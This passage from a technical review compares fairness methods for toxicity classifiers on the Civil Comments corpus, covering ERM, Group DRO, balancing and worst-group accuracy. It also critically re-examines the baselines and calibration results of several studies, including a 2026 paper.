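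These methods pull the estimates for unusual groups towards those for the rest, and Khodak and colleagues warn that this biases the results towards less disparity. If a classifier performed far worse on comments about transgender people than on any others, and the test set contained only a few of them, the adjusted score would understate the problem. Reports should therefore give each group's separate score and its interval beside the adjusted score.

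## What fairness studies have found, and whether their results can be compared

Researchers have used Civil Comments to compare training methods, audit existing models, estimate how often comments attack particular groups, and test new statistical tools. Papers on training methods are the easiest to compare because many of them report worst-group accuracy on the *WILDS* version. But the scores they report for ordinary training alone range from 2.2% to 66.2%, so how much a new method appears to improve on ordinary training depends heavily on which score it is compared with.

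### How ordinary training and Group DRO work

In ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a model gives each training comment a probability of being toxic, and a loss measures how wrong that probability is. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A toxic comment with a score of 0.2 therefore has a loss of 1.61, while a non-toxic comment with the same score has a loss of 0.22. The program takes a small batch of comments, averages their losses, adjusts the model slightly to lower that average, and moves on to the next batch. Over all *n* comments, the aim is to minimise

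*(1 / n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)*

where *f(xᵢ)* is the model's score for comment *i*, *yᵢ* is its label and *ℓ* is the loss.

Every comment counts equally in the average training loss, so a group's influence depends on its size. Toxic comments that mention other religions make up 0.4% of the *WILDS* test set. If their share of the training set is similar, adding a full point to the loss on each of them would raise the average by only 0.004.

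Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

*highest value of Σ q_g × L_g, over all weights q_g that add up to 1*

Here *L_g* is the average loss in group *g*. The sum is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In practice the program moves towards that group gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Calculate each group's average loss on a batch.
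3. Multiply each group's weight by *e* to the power *η × L_g*, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

The number *η* sets how fast the weights change. Idrissi and colleagues fixed it at 0.1. The table applies that value to their four training groups, using invented losses held constant throughout.

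| Group | Share of training comments | Loss | Weight after 1 update | Weight after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 55.1% | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| Non-toxic, any identity | 33.6% | 0.2 | 23.9% | 0.5% |
| Toxic, any identity | 6.6% | 1.0 | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| Toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 1.2 | 26.4% | 72.5% |

ERM in effect uses the second column as its weights. After 50 updates, Group DRO gives 99% of the weight to toxic comments, which are 11% of the data. In real training, the losses would change as the model learned to flag more comments. They would fall on toxic comments and rise on harmless ones, and the weights would shift back.

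### The 2020 baselines

For its baselines, *WILDS* used DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT had already been trained on general text, and the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the toxicity labels. ERM's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group, while the best Group DRO model's was 89.9% and 70.0%. Average accuracy is a poor measure of either model's quality, because a classifier that never flagged anything would get about 89%, barely below the Group DRO model's average.

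Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally had already raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, so most of the gain did not require Group DRO. *WILDS* also tested two methods that add a penalty to the loss. CORAL encourages the model to represent different groups in statistically similar ways. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) encourages a representation on which the same final classifier works best for every group. Both scored about 66%, ten points above ERM.

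*WILDS* attributes both methods' scores to sampling equally from each training group rather than to their penalties, because sampling that way without a penalty also scored about 66%. The best penalty strength the team found was the weakest it tried. Yang and colleagues later reported a result that fits this explanation, with IRM scoring 63.2%, no better than ERM at 63.7%. *WILDS* does mention an experiment by Adragna and colleagues in which IRM helped minority groups, but that experiment used a simplified version of the corpus with artificially constructed training and test conditions.

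### Which groups the errors fall on

*WILDS* reports average accuracies for its balanced model, which are more informative than the worst score. The table sorts the eight identities by the share of their test comments that are toxic, which is calculated from the group sizes.

| Comments that mention | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic | Accuracy on toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
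| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

Across identity groups, the model's accuracy on harmless comments has an almost perfect negative correlation with the share of comments that are toxic. The model wrongly flags 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. It also catches a larger share of the toxic comments that mention Black people than of those that mention any other group. Both results are consistent with the model treating some identity mentions as a sign of toxicity.

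Toxic comments that raters missed can produce the same pattern, but in the earlier example they created a gap of under 4 points. The gap here is over 20 points, so such label errors are unlikely to explain most of it. Harmless comments about race may also be harder to judge. The usual way to separate difficulty from bias is to train a model on one group alone and see how well it does. *WILDS* could not do this because comments that mention Black people are under 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model.

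Estimates of how often comments attack a group measure something different from these accuracies. Shanmugam and Pierson's estimates, for example, describe comments and their labels and don't test a classifier. The two kinds of result are still related, because the table shows that a classifier is most likely to flag harmless comments in the groups where toxic comments are most common.

### Balancing the data works about as well

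In 2021 Idrissi and colleagues asked whether special methods were needed. They fine-tuned BERT with seven methods, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each, and ran every combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
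| ERM | no | 61.3% (2.0) |
| Just Train Twice | no | 67.8% (1.6) |
| Sample both classes equally | no | 67.5% (0.6) |
| Discard comments until the classes are equal | no | 51.2% (3.0) |
| Sample all four groups equally | yes | 72.0% (1.9) |
| Discard comments until the groups are equal | yes | 71.8% (1.4) |
| Group DRO | yes | 69.9% (1.2) |

Sampling the four groups equally amounts to fixing Group DRO's weights at 25% each, and it did at least as well as letting them vary. The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly in the paper's statistical test. Discarding comments until every group is as small as the smallest, which has 12,731, leaves 50,924 of the 269,038 training comments, or 19%. A model trained on this subset beat ERM trained on all the comments by more than 10 points. Across the paper's four datasets, one pass through the training data typically took 5 minutes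 with this method and 39 with Group DRO.

The exception is the method that equalises only the two classes by discarding comments, which did worse than ERM. The combination of less data and a remaining link between identity and toxicity seems to explain the low score. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the method may discard too many comments from rare groups, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it keeps about 11,600 harmless comments that mention an identity, nearly as many as the successful version. Unlike that version, it leaves toxicity more common among comments that mention an identity (about 61%) than among the others (40%), so an identity mention still helps the model guess the label. Sampling the classes equally leaves the same imbalance but lets the model learn from every harmless comment, and it scored 16 points higher.

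Some balancing methods gave unstable results. Among the five best runs for equal class sampling, worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, so a researcher who tried only a few settings could easily have reported that the method failed. Methods that reweight comments also tended to peak early in training and then get worse, while discarding comments by group was steadier.

### What the 2023 comparison measured

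Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 methods in 2023. They tried 16 random settings per method on BERT, kept the best, and reran it with three seeds. For the results below, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. This shows the best each method could do, but nobody deploying a classifier could choose settings that way.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Overall AUC |
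|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.4% | 63.7% | 79.2% | 0.900 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.3% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 0.882 |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 79.9% | 0.888 |
| Reweighting | 82.5% | 72.5% | 80.6% | 0.895 |
| Resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 0.893 |
| LISA | 82.7% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 0.891 |

LISA, which trains on mixtures of examples from the same group or from different groups, beat resampling by 0.4 points. That gap is about the size of the standard deviations, so resampling again did about as well as a more complex method.

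The last two columns suggest that the gains came mostly from flagging more comments, which caught more toxic ones but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. A lower threshold could have done the same. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 6.9 points but raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, by only 0.7. Its overall AUC fell, and no method in the paper's results had a higher overall AUC than ERM. AUC measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so it should have risen if these methods had made the model better at telling them apart. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because ranking could have improved within one small group without raising the overall AUC.

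Of the comments that the ERM model flagged, 57.8% were toxic, compared with 49.6% for the Group DRO model. Group DRO also had a higher expected calibration error, at 12.2 points compared with 8.1 for ERM. Across their datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision and higher calibration error.

Methods designed to break a misleading link between a feature and the label have limited scope in Civil Comments, because the association between identity and toxicity is only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Waterbirds, a popular test built from pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the association between background and label is 0.87. Yang and colleagues classify Civil Comments as a dataset with unequal class sizes and unequally common identities. Much of the improvement on it comes from correcting the class imbalance.

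### Two linear classifiers in 2026

Recent studies have not all used larger models. Chen and colleagues deliberately used a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word or short phrase in a comment. This let them compare training objectives cheaply, over 20 repetitions, without trying to match the best available scores. Their method builds on credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions treated as equally plausible. It first drops unusual training comments, without looking at their labels, and then minimises

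*(1 − ε) × highest group loss + ε × highest loss on any single comment*

where *ε* sets how much protection to buy against comments that the groups fail to describe. In practice the second part uses a smoothed version of the maximum.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% | 86.9 points |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% | 31.4 points |
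| New method | 82.8% | 51.6% | 31.2 points |

The new method beat Group DRO by 6.0 points in the worst group, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain. Dropping unusual comments doesn't explain it either, because Group DRO scored 45.3% on the same reduced data. But average accuracy rose by almost as much, so the new method improved the classifier overall and hardly changed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

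*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, November 2026), which tests a new auditing tool, also uses a linear classifier. Mansouri trained it on the frequencies of words and word pairs, giving the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight. Among 18 groups, its accuracy was lowest on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%. It wrongly flagged the other 56% as toxic, twice the rate of the balanced DistilBERT model in *WILDS*.

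Neither 2.2% nor 44.0% shows how linear classifiers perform in general. The 89.1% average for Chen and colleagues' ERM model indicates that it almost never flagged a comment, so its worst group must consist of toxic comments it missed. Mansouri's model flagged too many comments. Class balancing probably accounts for much of the contrast, although the two models also represented the text differently.

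The tool Mansouri tested estimates how much information about toxicity remains in a model's scores after removing what a nuisance variable, here the mention of an identity, can explain. It identified harmless comments about Muslims as the weakest group, with an accuracy of 60.1%, although another group had lower accuracy. A control weakens the case for using the tool on this corpus, because the overall information score was almost the same with the real identity annotations (0.587) as with random numbers in their place (0.588). Using a variable that another model had learned to predict from the text lowered the score to 0.499. Mansouri acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how an identity mention is represented. Most of the paper's evidence comes from another dataset, Waterbirds.

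### Existing models and training-data overlap

Unlike all these studies, audits test finished models without retraining them on the corpus. The 2019 test of Perspective is the original example. More recent audits cover general-purpose language models. The work on compressing Gemma used the corpus for a Kaggle-style fairness score, and Yue had Claude and Qwen models relabel reply threads. None of these results can be compared with a worst-group accuracy of 70%, because the Perspective and Gemma scores are based on AUC and Yue measured agreement with crowd raters. A prompted model's results also depend on the wording of its instructions, whereas a fine-tuned model has learned directly from the same kind of crowd labels that are used to score it.

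Language models may also have been trained on the test data. The comments have been public since 2017 and their toxicity labels since 2019. BERT and DistilBERT were pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, so prior exposure is unlikely to have affected their scores. But the training data of a model built from a large collection of recent web text could include both the comments and their labels.

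Memorised labels would be a more serious problem than memorised text, since recognising a comment does not reveal how its four raters scored it. Yue's results are slightly reassuring about one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which agreed with the crowd majority less than a single rater did. That would be odd if it were reproducing memorised labels, though it may still have seen the text. An auditor could reword a sample of comments, have new raters confirm that the toxicity is unchanged, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. A clear drop on the reworded comments would suggest memorisation.

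### One method, many scores

ERM should be the easiest method to compare across papers, because it ignores groups and has no special components. These are some of its published worst-group accuracies.

| Study | Model | Test groups | How settings were chosen | Runs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | linear | 16, overlapping | validation, worst case | 20 | 2.2% |
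| *WILDS* | DistilBERT | 16, overlapping | four learning rates, early stopping | 5 | 56.0% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | BERT | not specified | validation, worst group | 5 | 61.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, main comparison | BERT | 16, comments copied | test, worst group | 3 | 63.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, comparison of models | BERT | 16, comments copied | validation, worst group | probably 3 | 66.2% |

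*All use the WILDS splits, but Yang and colleagues drop comments that mention none of the eight identities.*

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* adds another figure, 57.2%, on the same 16 groups. Leaving out the linear model, the scores span 10 points.

The choice of language model could explain much of that. Yang and colleagues trained five models with ERM on the same data and chose their settings in two ways, by performance on the worst group in the validation set and by performance on the worse of the two classes. The second method needs no identity labels.

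| Model | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by worst class |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| RoBERTa | 63.1% | 61.0% |
| SciBERT | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| DistilBERT | 59.6% | 51.8% |
| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Changing from DistilBERT to BERT raises the score in the first column by 6.6 points. *WILDS* used DistilBERT and Idrissi and colleagues used BERT, so the choice of model alone could explain the 5.3-point difference between their scores. Larger or later models do not always score higher here. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on much more text, scored lower. GPT-2 probably scored 14.7% because it flagged too few comments, as Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to mistakes, raised its score to 49.0%.

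The rule for selecting settings can matter as much as the model. ERM does not use group labels in training, so the two columns differ only in how the researchers picked the settings. The gap is 7.8 points for DistilBERT but only 0.6 for BERT. Selecting by average accuracy is usually worse than selecting by worst-class accuracy. Across the methods that Yang and colleagues tested on Civil Comments, it left worst-group accuracy an average of 13.7 points below the best achievable, compared with 3.2 points for worst-class accuracy. A team without identity labels can therefore avoid most of the loss by using worst-class accuracy. The 10.5-point difference between these two rules is larger than the 6.9 points that separate Group DRO from ERM in the same paper.

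The training data probably contribute too. About 18% of the comments that Yang and colleagues used are toxic, compared with 11% in the full *WILDS* data. A model trained on a higher share of toxic examples tends to give higher scores, which helps when its worst group consists of toxic comments it misses. None of the studies compared here appears to have isolated this effect, so its size is unknown.

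Chance accounts for a smaller part of the difference. The standard deviation between runs was 3.6 points in *WILDS* and 2.0 in the study by Idrissi and colleagues. With five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the actual difference is nearly three times that. Even so, scores can vary within a single paper. Yang and colleagues report both 63.7% and 66.2% for BERT. The lower score came from choosing by test results, which should give the higher score if the candidates are the same, so the two figures must come from different sets of runs or settings.

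Validation scores are even less stable. The ERM models in *WILDS* averaged 50.5% on the validation set and 56.0% on the test set. The validation set is a third the size of the test set, and its smallest group would have only about 175 comments. Researchers use these imprecise scores to choose the model settings that produce all the other results.

These effects overlap, so their sum would exceed the total spread. Separating them would require one team to vary the model, the data and the selection rule one at a time.

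### Why the gain from Group DRO keeps shrinking

Placing Group DRO beside ERM shows how much a claimed gain owes to its baseline.

| Study | ERM | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS* | 56.0% | 70.0% | 14.0 points |
| *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* | 57.2% | 70.0% | 12.8 points |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3% | 69.9% | 8.6 points |
| Yang and colleagues | 63.7% | 70.6% | 6.9 points |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy stays within one point across the studies, although they use different models, training groups and selection rules. Nearly all the variation in its gain over ERM comes from differences in ERM's accuracy. The similarity of the Group DRO results may be partly luck. It would also make sense if Group DRO mainly balances false positives and false negatives, because it would then correct a model that flags too few comments as toxic, however many it misses. ERM has no such correction,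 and its worst-group accuracy depends on how many comments score above 0.5.

Differences between the better methods are much smaller than this. Equal group sampling beat Group DRO by 2.1 points in 2021, and LISA beat resampling by 0.4 in 2023. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, the better version of the new method beat class reweighting by 1.2. Switching from DistilBERT to BERT changes ERM's score by more than any of these margins, so if a table takes each method's score from a different paper, the ranking may depend more on the papers' set-ups than on their methods.

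### Comparisons that hold up

A comparison is soundest when one team trains every method on the same model and data, tries a similar number of settings for each, and chooses among them by the same rule. By that standard, the finding that simple balancing performs about as well as Group DRO is well supported, because two teams reached it separately. Chen and colleagues' gain over Group DRO is also convincing for linear classifiers, but it is unclear whether it would hold for BERT, since a linear model leaves far more room for improvement.

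Borrowing a baseline from another paper can nearly double a method's apparent gain. Idrissi and colleagues' BERT model with equal class sampling scored 67.5%, which is 6.2 points above their own ERM model but 11.5 points above the one in *WILDS*. The extra 5.3 points come from the difference between the two ERM models, not from sampling. Authors proposing a new method can avoid this problem by rerunning two baselines: ERM with its threshold chosen on the validation set, and equal sampling of the groups. If the new method beats only ERM at a threshold of 0.5, it may only have moved the threshold.

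Patterns across groups are easier to compare between papers than levels of bias are. In the balanced *WILDS* model, Mansouri's audit and the 2019 test of Perspective, bias towards toxicity was strongest, or nearly so, for comments that mention Black people. The three classifiers are quite different, and Perspective and Mansouri's model were tested six or seven years apart. Because the results still agree, the problem is unlikely to be specific to one model or training method. The agreement is weaker evidence about the comments themselves, because all three tests relied on the same crowd's labels, and a mistake in those labels would recur in every study that used them.

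## Checking one 2026 calibration study from its published tables

Readers can check much of Surana's May 2026 paper, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, from its published tables alone, because they give group sizes, AUCs and calibration errors for eight identities. The paper also examines whether a classifier's probabilities are less reliable for comments about some groups than for others, which most work on the corpus does not cover.

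### What the study did and found

Surana sampled 200,000 comments from the 1.8 million in the corpus, kept the toxic share at 8%, and set aside 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Surana applied a cut-off of 0.5 to both toxicity and identity, then trained three DistilBERT models. The first used ordinary training (ERM). The second used reweighting, with each comment weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, up to a limit of 50. The third used Group DRO.

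| | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Overall ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Background ECE | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BPSN AUC, Black | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap, white | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Calibration gap, Black | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
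| Calibration gap, Jewish | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |

*The calibration gap is a group's ECE minus the background's.*

The ERM model looked well calibrated overall, but its ECE was significantly higher for all eight identities than for the background. Reweighting raised BPSN AUC for every identity, by 0.06 to 0.12, but lowered BNSP AUC and widened the calibration gaps. Under Group DRO, no gap differed significantly from zero, but only because calibration was poor everywhere. Reweighting and Group DRO also gave some harmless comments about identity groups a toxicity score above 0.99, which ERM never did.

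The study also tested abstention, in which a classifier leaves its least confident predictions to a person. When the ERM model abstained on 30% of comments, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, counting only the comments it still classified. The error rate for comments that mention white people was still 11 points above the background's. Under Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more. Surana concludes that no method is best on every measure and cautiously prefers reweighting.

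The paper states several limits. Some groups are small, all the models are DistilBERT, and ECE depends on the choice of bins. It also says that a comment mentioning several identities counts towards only one group.

### The transfer test on HateXplain

Surana also ran the ERM model, without further training, on 1,924 posts from HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech. AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, little better than guessing. Surana treats this as a warning about deployment and draws no conclusions about fairness from it. That is sensible, because results from a model that can barely rank posts show little about how it treats groups.

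Some of the fall probably comes from a change in what counts as toxic. The study counted only hate speech as toxic, so posts that HateXplain's raters found offensive but not hateful became harmless examples. Many of them would be toxic under the Civil Comments definition. Suppose they make up 40% of the harmless posts, and the classifier scores them just like hate speech but separates both from ordinary posts with an AUC of 0.94. Its measured AUC would be

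*0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.76*

On those assumptions, the labels explain nearly half of the fall. The rest would still be a large failure to transfer.

### Unchecked comments in the background

The paper doesn't say how the 78% of comments that raters never checked for identity were handled. Its group sizes suggest that they were counted as mentioning no identity. The expected number of comments for each identity in a random sample of 20,000 can be calculated from the counts that Borkan and colleagues published for the whole training file and the number of checked comments that TensorFlow lists.

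| Comments that mention | Count in the study | Expected from the whole file | Expected from checked comments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 506 | 493 | 2,196 |
| Female | 566 | 592 | 2,638 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 122 | 543 |

The study's counts are all within about one standard error of those in the middle column and far from those in the last. The size of the background also fits the middle column. About 4,490 of 20,000 random comments would have been checked, and 40% of the checked comments that Idrissi and colleagues counted mention at least one of the eight *WILDS* identities. At that rate, about 1,800 comments would fall outside the background, and the study has 1,783.

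If this inference is right, about 15,500 of the 18,217 background comments, or 85%, have no identity labels. The study could have counted them as background by using code like that in Google's tutorial, which turns missing identity fields into "false".

Each group's own ECE is unaffected, because it uses only comments that raters checked. The gap between a group and the background is less reliable, since the unchecked comments may be easier to score. Lost precision is a larger problem. A sample of the same size from the identity-labelled subset would have had about four and a half times as many comments in each group, cutting the margins of error by more than half.

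### Groups that must overlap

According to the paper, each comment belongs only to the group for the first identity it mentions. However, some test comments must count in more than one group, because the eight reported groups add up to 2,427 and only 1,783 test comments are outside the background. The average is at least 1.36 groups per non-background comment, almost the same as the 1.37 identities per comment in the *WILDS* training data.

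This makes the results more useful than the paper's description suggests. The white group, for example, appears to include every comment labelled as mentioning white people, even those that also mention another identity. But the white and Black groups share some comments, so their results are not independent evidence. The tables can't show whether the study used the first-match rule in training, where it would affect the reweighted and Group DRO models.

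### Harmless comments scored above 0.99

Surana reports that the reweighted model scored 3.8% of harmless comments mentioning white people above 0.99, along with 2.5% of those mentioning Muslims and 4.3% of those mentioning gay people. A site that automatically removed everything above 0.99 would delete these comments. The paper doesn't give the number of harmless comments in each group, but its percentages for the three models at two thresholds fit totals of about 183 for white people, 202 for Muslims and 94 for gay people.

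| Harmless comments that mention | Above 0.99, reweighted | Share, with 95% interval | Above 0.99, ERM | Upper limit for ERM | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7 of 183 | 3.8% (1.9% to 7.7%) | 0 | 2.1% | p = 0.016 |
| Muslim | 5 of 202 | 2.5% (1.1% to 5.7%) | 0 | 1.9% | p = 0.063 |
| Gay or lesbian | 4 of 94 | 4.3% (1.7% to 10.4%) | 0 | 3.9% | p = 0.125 |

*Counts are inferred from rounded percentages. Intervals and limits use the Wilson method.*

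The paired test looks at comments that only one of the two models scored above 0.99. If the models were equally prone to such scores, each of these comments would be as likely to come from one model as from the other. All seven in the white group came from the reweighted model, which would happen by chance with probability

*2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016*

Only the result for the white group is significant at the usual 5% level on its own. If the 16 comments across the three groups are all different, the combined probability is about 0.00003, so the reweighted model almost certainly produces more of these errors than the ERM model. The rate for any one group is far less certain. For comments that mention gay people, the true rate could be under 2% or over 10%.

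The labels add some doubt. The paper prints five misclassified comments from the white group. Four of them have a reweighted score of about 0.99, so they could be most of the seven. One of those four calls people in Charlottesville "Nazi scum", and another says someone "needs to taste trash himself". Raters labelled both as non-toxic, but many readers would call them rude. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" is a clearer mistake by the model.

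The paper also doesn't report the share of harmless background comments scored above 0.99. Its figures therefore show that reweighting creates very confident errors on comments about these groups, but not that such errors are more common there than elsewhere. The number of toxic comments each model scored above 0.99 is also missing. If ERM rarely scores any comment that high, its zero rate of these errors is less impressive, because a site using that threshold would remove almost nothing.

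### Calibration gaps near the bottom of their intervals

The study's most distinctive claim is that ERM is miscalibrated on every identity group. Surana tests this by resampling the test comments 1,000 times and checking whether the 95% interval for each gap excludes zero. All eight intervals do. But ECE is biased upwards in small groups, and this test doesn't remove that bias.

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains the problem for a closely related measure, the average absolute distance between a calibration curve and perfect calibration. Resampling-based intervals for this measure shift upwards and can never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also warns that tests based on uncorrected calibration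 error reject well-calibrated models too often.

Surana's gaps are each group's ECE minus the background's, so their intervals could in principle include zero. But for ERM, the background's ECE is only 0.010, and chance alone would probably produce a higher ECE in groups this small.

The intervals give some indication of how much of each gap is noise. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the measured error in each bin is pure chance, and resampling adds a second, equally large chance error. The combined error is about √2 times as large as either one alone, so the resampled ECEs should average about 1.4 times the measured ECE. If real miscalibration is much larger than the noise, the ratio of average resampled ECE to measured ECE should be close to 1. The table's estimates of this ratio use the midpoint of each interval as the average resampled gap and add back the background's ECE.

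| Comments that mention | Comments | ERM gap | 95% interval | Ratio, ERM | Ratio, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 83 | +0.134 | 0.096 to 0.205 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | +0.087 | 0.075 to 0.166 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| Black | 146 | +0.085 | 0.077 to 0.180 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| Muslim | 247 | +0.061 | 0.053 to 0.111 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| White | 276 | +0.077 | 0.064 to 0.144 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
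| Christian | 474 | +0.032 | 0.025 to 0.060 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Male | 506 | +0.033 | 0.030 to 0.066 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Female | 566 | +0.029 | 0.026 to 0.060 | 1.36 | 1.02 |

For Black mentions, the ERM result looks like what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. The ratios for most other groups fall between the two extremes, which suggests a mixture of real miscalibration and noise. This diagnostic is rough, because the midpoint of a lopsided interval isn't exactly its average, but it is enough to undermine the claim that ERM is significantly miscalibrated on every identity.

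The reweighted model's gaps are much better supported. Its ratios are all close to 1, and its interval for comments about white people (0.182 to 0.288) lies entirely above ERM's. Reweighting therefore made calibration worse for those comments, and probably for comments about Black people. For comments about Muslims and Jews, the two models' intervals overlap too much to tell whether it did.

Other data also show that measured calibration error grows proportionally more in small samples when a model is well calibrated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used samples of different sizes to test models that predict death after a heart attack. The measured error of a well-calibrated model roughly tripled, from 0.0044 with 32,000 patients to 0.0130 with 500, while the error of a poorly calibrated model rose only from 0.0159 to 0.0194. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language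 models, calibration was so poor that cutting the sample from 500 sentences to 50 raised average ECE only from 0.240 to 0.263.

### How much of the Jewish gap could be noise

The largest ERM gap, +0.134, is for the smallest group, the 83 comments that mention Jewish people. The hypothetical group of 80 comments in the section on group size had an expected ECE of 0.078 under perfect calibration. With 83 comments and the same mix of scores, the expected ECE is 0.077. Subtracting the background's ECE of 0.010 gives an expected gap of 0.067, half the reported gap.

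The estimate depends on the spread of the classifier's scores for these comments, which the paper doesn't report. Chance would produce a gap of about 0.05 if more of the scores are close to zero, and could produce one of about 0.10 if they are more spread out.

These figures are upper estimates of the effect of noise for each mix of scores, because noise inflates ECE less when a model really is miscalibrated. The interval gives a lower estimate. Its midpoint is 0.017 above the measured gap, and subtracting that shift from the measured gap is a simple correction for the bias. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that such corrections usually remove too little when the bias is large. With the middle mix of scores, noise probably accounts for between an eighth and a half of the Jewish gap, and the true gap is around 0.07 to 0.12. The smallest group therefore has one of the more credible ERM gaps,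 although 83 comments are too few to determine how large that gap is.

The choice of bins also adds uncertainty. Surana expects different bins to change the ECE values but not the order of the methods. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of medical risk models, gives this some support. Switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of cases changed a group's ECE by 0.010 on average, and the same third of the patient characteristics remained the worst calibrated. But the largest change was 0.069, more than twice the ERM gap for male or female mentions.

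### Why the Group DRO results need a second look

The paper's intervals for Group DRO are too wide to establish its claim that the method eliminates the calibration gaps. For comments that mention white people, the interval runs from −0.012 to +0.078, so it includes a gap as large as ERM's. For those that mention Jewish people, it extends to +0.122.

The Group DRO figures also seem inconsistent with each other. When all comments share the same bins, the overall ECE can't exceed the weighted average of its parts' ECEs. The background makes up 91% of the test set and has an ECE of 0.118. The overall ECE could reach 0.134 only if the other 9% had an ECE of at least 0.30, but none of the eight reported groups is above 0.145. The overall and group figures may come from different runs or calculations. The reweighted model's figures have a smaller mismatch of the same kind.

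The temperature scaling results are also odd. This method corrects a model's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a number *T*, and values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. The study found that *T* = 1.0 was best for all three models and gives a different explanation for each. Finding the same value for three such different models could also mean that the search for *T* was too coarse or had a fault.

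The finding that abstention fails under Group DRO conflicts with earlier work on the same corpus. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained BERT on the 448,000 identity-labelled comments, with four groups defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. Under ERM, abstaining more raised average accuracy but sometimes lowered accuracy in the worst group. Under Group DRO, worst-group accuracy improved consistently as the model abstained more.

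Surana attributes the failure to the model's high ECE, but that doesn't explain it. A model whose scores were all 0.13 too high would have a high ECE but could still make most of its mistakes near 0.5, where abstention would catch them. A more likely cause is how this model was trained. The paper reports that background comments still held 83% of the group weight after Surana slowed the weight updates to stabilise training. Group DRO therefore gave identity groups little of the extra weight it is meant to give them. The failure may be real for this model, but it is weak evidence about Group DRO in general.

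The ERM result is better supported. Jones and colleagues also found that abstention helped groups with high accuracy more than groups with low accuracy. Surana writes that the error rate for comments that mention white people is 14% or more at every level of abstention, but the accompanying table implies about 12% once the model abstains on 30% of comments. Even 12% is at least 16 times the overall rate of 0.75%.

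### Why the ranking gaps hold up

The strongest results concern how the ERM model ranks comments. Its BPSN AUC is 0.780 for white mentions and 0.764 for Black mentions, compared with 0.912 for Christian and 0.880 for female mentions. By the small-group approximation, the margin of error is about 0.04 for white mentions and at most 0.06 for Black mentions, so the differences are much larger than chance would explain.

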